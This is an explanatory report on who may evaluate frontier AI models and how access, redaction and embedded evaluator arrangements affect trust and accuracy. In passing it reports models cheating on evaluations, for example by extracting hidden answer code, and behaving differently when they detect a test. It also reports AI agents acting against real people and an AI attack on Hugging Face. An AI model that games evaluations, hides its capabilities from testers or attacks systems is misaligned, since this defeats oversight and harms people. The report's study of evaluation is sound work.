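# Restricting Who May Evaluate Frontier AI Models: Effects on Trust, Accuracy and Cost

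## What frontier model evaluations are and how access to them can be limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best known of them. Developers, and sometimes others, run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about its risks. Governments run two of the most prominent, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private, such as METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

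Most people who rely on evaluation results had no part in producing them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and instead act on public signals such as leaderboards, technical reports and news coverage. Officials therefore have to decide how far to believe a test that somebody else ran, often on a model that few outsiders have examined closely. Gatekeeping means limiting who may run evaluations, contribute tests, see the evidence or publish results. It can change what a test finds and, separately, whether officials believe the finding.

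### One evaluation, from risk to claim

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Such an evaluation is accurate to the degree that its conclusion matches the facts about the model. It can fail to report a real danger or defect (a missed flaw, or false negative) or report one that is not real (a false alarm, or false positive). Either error can occur at any stage of the work.

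Evaluators start by choosing a risk to test for. METR tested whether the model could fully automate AI research, which bears on a "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. It measured the model's capabilities rather than its alignment (whether its conduct matches what its developers intend) because it judged that catastrophic risk from current models is limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment. AISI picks the areas with the greatest potential for harm, then maps how a capability could lead to harm in the world, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Evaluators can miss a danger because they didn't choose to test for it, or because they tested only a related one. AISI found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a weak result in one area is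 little evidence about the others. Evaluators can also raise a false alarm if they leave out an obstacle that would stop a real attacker when they map how harm could occur.

Someone also has to write the tasks. METR's suite consists mainly of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success condition that a computer can check. To measure difficulty, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. This is expensive for long tasks. When METR (2026) released a new version of the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) noted the same month that using different conventions for the human times could alone change a model's score by a factor of more than 1.25.

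Bad tasks can make a model's score too high or too low. In the January overhaul, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily exploit it. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a well-known customer-service test. Without those tasks, the average score for consistent success roughly doubled, from 20.8% to 40.0%. In a test for dangerous abilities, tasks this flawed would hide what a model can do and cause evaluators to miss a flaw.

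The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. METR runs the model in a scaffold, software that supplies tools and feeds the results of each action back to the model. It adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Weak elicitation mostly leads evaluators to miss flaws. AISI warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that a model with a 5% success rate on a budget of 2 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) might reach 30% on 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that matters for risk. Refusals also mislead, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour,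 according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability if evaluators tune the set-up on the tasks they later score. For these reasons, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a testing configuration only.

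METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes in the same runs gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described as nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

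Any way of scoring an answer obtained by cheating can mislead. Counting it as a success raises a false alarm by crediting the model with a skill it did not show, while counting it as a failure may hide a skill the model would have shown if the shortcut had been closed. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for the behaviour attempted to cheat, and AISI staff now read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result. Ordinary bugs also distort results. Kirgis and colleagues record that one scoring error in METR's tasks understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, by 16%.

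Officials receive claims about a model rather than its scores. For example, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but readers of the published report cannot easily check it.

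Even when a test score is sound, it remains difficult to predict from it how a model will behave in the world and what harm it might do there, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows why the qualifications attached to a finding matter. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a foothold in the network, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An official who ignored those qualifications would be wrongly alarmed about well-defended networks. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing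 part. Treating that failure as proof that industrial systems are safe would risk missing a flaw.

### What a gate can close

Restrictions can apply to running the tests, contributing them, seeing the evidence or publishing the results, and a person barred from one of these may still be allowed to do another.

An evaluator needs a version of the model that suits the test. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Members of the public can query a released model, but its safeguards remain in place, and a refusal may tell them little about what the model could do without them. Some limits on testing are for safety, not to protect reputation or commercial secrets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one test took sustained action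 against real people, and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet access and monitoring.

People can contribute a test without having access to the model. When the government bodies AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they ran a public benchmark developed by Carnegie Mellon University (CAISI, 2026). Contributors may have little say over how their tests are used. One person who wrote a task for METR's suite distrusts the completion times METR estimated for it (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*).

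The evidence behind a score consists of transcripts, the model's written reasoning, the instructions it received and the grader's decisions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that without such logs nobody can tell whether a pass reflects skill or a shortcut. Even an official evaluator, AISI, had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its cheating analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Restricting access can sometimes protect accuracy, however. The US standards agency NIST withholds the test data in a new evaluation programme from developers so that the answers do not leak into training and inflate the scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

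Finally, a developer can limit what evaluators publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood the review to cover only confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. When a developer has this right, officials cannot tell from published reports alone whether a less favorable report went unpublished.

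### Depth and breadth

Depth of access is how much of a model and its developer an evaluator can inspect, from ordinary queries to internal systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. METR had this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for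 most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Breadth of participation is how many evaluators, and how many kinds, can take part. A single rule can increase depth while reducing breadth, or the reverse. Suppose a company ends query access for twenty university groups and uses the freed staff time to host one embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The company can truthfully announce that it has expanded outside access, because depth has increased even though breadth has fallen. A public query service instead gives thousands of testers shallow access.

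Developers have reasons to give deeper access to fewer evaluators. Deeper access makes leaks of trade secrets and misuse more damaging, and supporting outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both problems but expect safeguards from other industries to ease them. A developer can still give many people deep access by releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can then examine the model's internals, though they may still know nothing about the training data.

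### Trust and the accuracy that would justify it

Institutional trust is the weight officials give a result because of the institution that produced it. Charnock and colleagues list more rigorous evaluation and greater stakeholder confidence as separate benefits of deeper access. They are right to separate them, because accuracy depends on the tasks, the elicitation, the scoring and the inference drawn from the results, while trust depends on what an official can see. That may be little more than a respected name or a credential (a visible mark of admission, such as a licence, an accreditation or a granted access agreement). AISI wrote in the same document that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because they are independent and that the science was too young for them to certify a system as safe.

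A house inspector makes the possible combinations concrete.

| | Accuracy rises | Accuracy does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | The inspector buys a damp meter and shows buyers how it works. The reports catch more damp, and buyers rely on them more. | The inspector pays to join a trade association that sets no exam and prints its crest on the same reports. Buyers rely on them more. |
| Trust does not rise | The inspector starts checking the attic and tells nobody. The reports improve, and buyers treat them as before. | The inspector changes the typeface of the reports. Nothing else changes. |

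The crest can help if buyers had been ignoring a competent inspector, because it brings their confidence closer to what the reports deserve. It does harm when it leads them to skip a second opinion on a house where the inspector has missed damp. METR tried to prevent that kind of mistake by warning that its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was not robust formal oversight that the public could rely on.

For a given AI model and a given question about it, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, a company or government may restrict who can run the tests, contribute to them, see the evidence or publish. If this makes officials more confident in the answer, does it also make the answer more likely to be right? Missed flaws and false alarms need separate counts, since a restriction may reduce one and increase the other. Any gain in accuracy also has to be weighed against the restriction's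 drawbacks, including the flaws that the excluded people would have found.

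## Who decides which evaluators get in, and on what grounds

In late 2026, the company that built a frontier model usually decided which outsiders could examine it closely. It picked the organisation, approved the people that organisation sent, set the limits of their access and could refuse any contract.

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights have been released, but METR has had to be invited to test the closed models that worry officials most. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. The three tests it marks "no company involvement" all cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

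### From non-disclosure agreements to desks in the office

OpenAI described the older kind of invitation in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes extracts from its contracts. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The extracts define confidential information broadly enough to cover the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. An assessor bound by these terms would have needed permission to tell an official what the contract forbade. OpenAI offered to pay every assessor, though some declined, and payment did not depend on the result.

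The terms for outside evaluators began to change in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

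On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of directors to oversee everyone else. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

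Each signatory can therefore choose its own auditor. It can also choose what sort of auditor, because "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. One is confirming that a company ran its monitoring as written, which doesn't require testing the model. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

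### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded team, from METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can mislead. It also wants them to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

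Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They work on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison does not fit how the METR employees got in, because a bank does not choose its government examiner or negotiate what the examiner may see.

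METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said Anthropic had wider power over this post and could redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

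METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what evidence is missing, which is more than they would have known under OpenAI's 2025 contracts. They still cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

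METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published under terms that look much worse on paper, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the team behind the November assessment had seen a great deal of other private data. Counting redactions would make the earlier arrangement look more open, but it had fewer because its reviewers had seen less that Anthropic wanted to hide.

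Losing the veto probably matters most when the evaluator and the company disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it also published a view that was awkward for Anthropic, that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

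### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will send six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

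*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each evaluator Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The evaluators get access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

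Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a clause bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If that model turned out to be dangerous, the board committee would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public version would omit it, so officials might not find out. Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

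Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its freedom to explain its own working conditions an essential part of the deal.

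OpenAI also keeps a list of employees approved to speak to assessors. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that outsiders find their blind spots through interviews. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

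OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not address employees who are worried and would rather management not know. They have the most to tell an evaluator and the strongest reason to avoid a conversation that OpenAI has joined.

Mowshowitz considers the programme a plausible way to meet the White House accord but a clear retreat from Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on the facts, at least for its own pilot, which it says is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An official who remembers the September promise could easily assume that the November announcement fulfilled it.

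### What governments choose, and what they might

Government testers are a partial alternative. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. CAISI has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and since 2025 its mandate has centred on national security. Under such agreements, a government chooses its own staff and questions, but the company still decides whether to give it access.

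The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

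The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications, and may apply stricter criteria for more sensitive access. Of the arrangements described here, this is the closest to an open application process, though the company still judges the applications. The AI Act itself goes further, because under it the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and can request access to the model, including its source code.

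American legislators have proposed two ways of taking the choice away from companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. The government would do the evaluating itself, so it wouldn't need to license anyone else. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced the same year, would license private evaluators. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits. A developer could still choose the most lenient of the designated bodies.

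By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Security, and how the RUSI matrix works

Companies give several reasons for keeping the number of evaluators small, and not all of them support the same restriction. Security is the reason outsiders have examined most closely. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copy.

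With support from Google, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies and evaluators. They produced a matrix that gives an indicative severity rating to each of seven risks under six types of access, which range from sending queries to accessing model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are used to identify suitable controls.

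Suppose an evaluator can query an unreleased model but has no other access to it. The row below shows how this type of access rates on all seven risks. The ratings and controls are illustrative and do not come from RUSI.

| Risk | What could happen with query access | Severity | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Very little, since the weights never leave the developer's servers | Low | Keep them there |
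| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains an imitation on thousands of saved answers | Medium | Log queries and cap their number |
| Model manipulation | Very little, since queries do not alter the weights | Low | Withhold permission to train the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A tester finds prompts that defeat the safeguards, and they spread | High | Report them privately and give the developer time to fix them |
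| Accidental exposure | A tester leaves transcripts on an open server | Medium | Store transcripts on a secured system |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses the tester's access key | Medium | Limit what each key can reach and spend |
| Access persistence | The key still works after the contract ends | Low | Give every key an expiry date |

None of these controls limits the number of evaluators, though some limit what each one can do. But if an evaluator can access the model's internals, theft becomes the worst risk, and a sensible developer would insist that the work happen on its own premises and machines. Both Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their embedded teams.

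The number of evaluators matters for deep access, because each organisation that can reach the weights gives attackers another way in. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker through. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 4.9% with five evaluators and 18.2% with twenty. If better security cuts each evaluator's risk to 0.2%, the combined risk for twenty falls to 3.9%, which is less than for the original five. These figures are invented, and a single theft of weights might be bad enough that even 3.9% is too much. But the example shows that a company can often reduce risk as much by setting stricter security conditions as by admitting fewer evaluators.

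Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill. The key worked only for public models, so the thief got computing time but no secrets, which is a good argument for limiting what each key can access. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents show that a well-known evaluator is not necessarily secure.

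Security concerns therefore justify a strict entry test, on-site work and a limit on how many organisations can access a model's internals, but they give little support for refusing ordinary query access to a university group that can keep an access key secure.

### Dangerous information

Some tests are risky because of what the tester learns. Developers often give biology and cybersecurity evaluators a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. A transcript from a good test of biological risk may contain the instructions the test was meant to detect.

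The case for limiting who may evaluate a model is strong when the tests expose people to dangerous information, such as pathogen protocols, because a company cannot make someone forget what they have seen. It can vet the testers in each dangerous field and let only a few of them see the most dangerous material. But this is no reason to turn away researchers who don't need such material, such as those testing whether a model lies about its work.

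For its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models, OpenAI invited a panel of subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves and how much it could help a novice. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage the risk of giving individual scientists this access, and did not limit it to a few established organisations.

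A company can also show an evaluator dangerous details that it leaves out of the published report. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria.

That arrangement is worth copying because an outsider who reads the unredacted text can tell the public whether a company has used safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, without revealing the dangerous part.

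### Trade secrets

Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as one of its two reasons for not publishing everything, particularly details of computing and training. An evaluator inside the company will see material that a competitor would pay for. Companies usually protect this material with non-disclosure agreements and cooling-off periods before evaluators join a rival. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods.

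Deciding how much a company should be able to redact from a published report is harder. Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Any firm would say this to protect its commercial interests, but it is also partly a safety argument, since a research shortcut that spreads to every laboratory could bring dangerous models sooner. Readers cannot tell from a redacted passage whether the company removed it for commercial or safety reasons.

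Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against this kind of confidentiality. Cotra thinks it is premature to assume, as much of the public discussion does, that outside groups will "verify" or "audit" what companies claim. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When methods are settled, a reader can accept a verdict without seeing the work behind it, as with a bridge inspection, where engineers agree on the procedure. Without settled methods, the verdict rests on the judgment of whoever saw the evidence, and others must be able to examine that judgment before they can build a standard on it.

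METR's November assessment supports Cotra's view. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly unsure what to make of it. Opinions from other evaluators would be useful on evidence this ambiguous.

Anthropic might well never have shown METR the evidence if it had expected the evidence to be published, and a redacted report by somebody who has seen the evidence is better than a complete report by somebody who hasn't. But a company can let more people read the full version under the same confidentiality agreement. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of OpenAI's parent foundation, and a company can protect its trade secrets and still send such findings to a second evaluator or a government institute as well. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A leaked training method would seriously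 harm the company, but that harm is not like the harm from leaked weights.

Protecting trade secrets justifies contracts and some redaction of evidence, but not withholding a conclusion about risk. It is also a weak reason to exclude anyone whose work doesn't require access to those secrets.

### Staff time and competence

Staff time is the ground that most directly supports limiting the number of evaluators, because a company that tried to work with fifty organisations at once would do it badly. An embedded team needs desks, computers, accounts and researchers who can explain what the team is looking at. Even a review without embedding can be slow. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to release, it spent several weeks sharing results and collecting recommendations.

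The restrictions create some of the burden. OpenAI staff have to approve the assessors, maintain the list of employees, join the conversations, attest to what employees said and review drafts for redactions. Looser terms would free some of that time to work with another evaluator. A rich company can also hire more people to do this work.

A shortage of places doesn't determine who should fill them. A company that can host four teams could pick them itself, rotate the places among qualified applicants, or let a government body choose. Only the first option lets the company avoid an evaluator it finds troublesome. The shortage also doesn't affect people who need only an access key and some free computing credit.

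Companies also worry, with reason, about incompetent evaluators, whose false alarms may take weeks to correct. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argued at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Solaiman pointed to AI agents in particular, because an evaluator who tests the model without its surrounding software may misjudge the product.

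Skilled outsiders sometimes lack the equipment to run an evaluation. The gpt-oss tests required OpenAI to deliberately train the model towards dangerous abilities, at a scale that few organisations outside the major companies could match. This was a good reason to limit who ran the tests, but not who reviewed them. OpenAI ran the tests itself and let outsiders criticise the methods and results. Their criticism changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had rejected and why.

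The need for competence supports setting a minimum standard for evaluators, but not limiting how many may meet it. Someone also has to check whether they meet it. The screening that Transluce describes covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but not whether an evaluator can find flaws.

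## How separating experts from outsiders produces authority

When OpenAI or Anthropic admits an evaluator, officials may start treating that evaluator as an expert and everyone else as an amateur. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how people draw lines between experts and amateurs and what they gain by it. Most of their cases come from the natural sciences, medicine and environmental regulation.

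Philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's proposal that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead examined how scientists themselves draw the line when they address the public or the government. Gieryn calls this boundary-work. Scientists exclude some other activity from science by presenting certain characteristics of their own work as what makes it scientific. They may do this to expand into another profession's territory, to expel rivals, or to protect their autonomy.

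### Why scientists draw the line

John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money and teaching time for science in Victorian Britain. The Church stood in the way because it claimed authority over natural events as well as spiritual ones, and the government still turned to it for national prayers against cattle plague and cholera. Engineers were also an obstacle, since their steam engines and telegraphs made it seem that Britain could progress without scientists. Tyndall described science as useful and grounded in observed facts when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against the engineers. Scientists, in this second description, sought hidden causes and cared little for profit, whereas brewers had learned when beer turned out well but not why. Gieryn thinks both descriptions were fair, and that Tyndall chose whichever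 one favoured scientists over the rival he faced. This didn't always work, and after sixteen years of advising the Board of Trade on lighthouses, Tyndall resigned in protest and the Board took the engineers' advice.

Edinburgh's anatomists treated phrenologists as outsiders, although the phrenologists already called themselves scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs for traits such as benevolence, and that an examiner could judge someone's character by feeling the skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists argued that phrenology was too vague to test and that only trained people could judge claims about the brain. Combe told audiences to observe nature for themselves and complained that the experts had already made up their minds. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh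 University refused Combe a chair, the city's School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of them.

Gieryn's third case concerns autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was learning from open American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities produce basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, so the government should look for leaks elsewhere. It also argued for better-funded research because basic science drives technology. These claims can both be true, since basic knowledge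 may lead to hardware in time, but the panel stressed the difference between basic and applied science to avoid blame and played it down to win support.

### How officials turn the line into authority

A line between experts and outsiders gives experts no authority unless other people respect it. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn traces the authority of science to the courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms where people decide whom to believe.

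Excluding outsiders gives experts authority, which in turn reinforces the exclusion. Once a group establishes who counts as an expert, the people inside come to share terms, tools and reference points. An official who cannot check their work hears them agreeing fluently and defers to them. They then receive committee seats, contracts and a place in legislation, which makes it harder for outsiders to join them.

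*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost credibility as it became more open about its reasoning. In the 1970s the agency had to restrict chemicals before anyone could prove that they caused cancer in people, so it inferred the danger largely from animal tests. It defended these inferences by explaining them in more and more detail. EPA had seven principles for identifying carcinogens in 1972 and seventeen by 1975, and by 1985 the White House science office had set out thirty-one. Each stated assumption gave manufacturers, courts and other agencies something new to attack. This is a reason to doubt that publication alone will win trust for AI evaluations.

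EPA then looked for support from outside scientists. According to Jasanoff, the conventional wisdom of the time was that they would improve both the quality and the objectivity of the science. The choice of scientists mattered a great deal. In 1981, EPA caused a furore when it defended a hands-off policy on formaldehyde by appealing to a "science court" made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff. It had more success with its Science Advisory Board, a standing committee of outside scientists. When the White House budget office held up new guidelines on cancer risk in 1986, EPA could answer that the board had reviewed and approved them. EPA issued the guidelines with help from a powerful congressional committee.

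Two rankings of environmental problems show how the name of the EPA's Science Advisory Board added authority. Seventy-five senior EPA staff produced the first by combining often scanty data with a lot of professional judgment. In 1989 a new EPA administrator asked the board to review it. The board's committee of forty-five experts wrote that values always will, and should, influence such a ranking, and its chairs called the job more policy-oriented than usual. The journal *Science* nevertheless covered the result under the headline "Counting on Science at EPA". Jasanoff concludes that an independent scientific body had made an exercise that plainly mixed science with policy look scientific. The evidence is limited to how the report was received, since nobody surveyed officials before and after, and the board may also have improved on the staff's work. But the committee was so frank about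 its value judgments that better science is unlikely to explain all of the change in how the ranking was seen.

Congress gave the board a statutory basis in 1978, and in 1986 it required EPA to consult the board before proposing limits on drinking water contaminants. The board's budget and number of reviews grew from 1984 on.

A shared vocabulary helped produce authority because it could hide choices. In the late 1970s, a group of US agencies wrote a joint document on cancer risk. Critics quoted by Jasanoff found political judgments hidden in its use of words such as "prudent" and "significant". The document did not mention what false alarms would cost. Some terms used by AI evaluators can hide choices in a similar way. "Time horizon" sounds like a plain measurement, but an official who hears only the term and one number would not know how much METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on a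 choice about how to score cheating.

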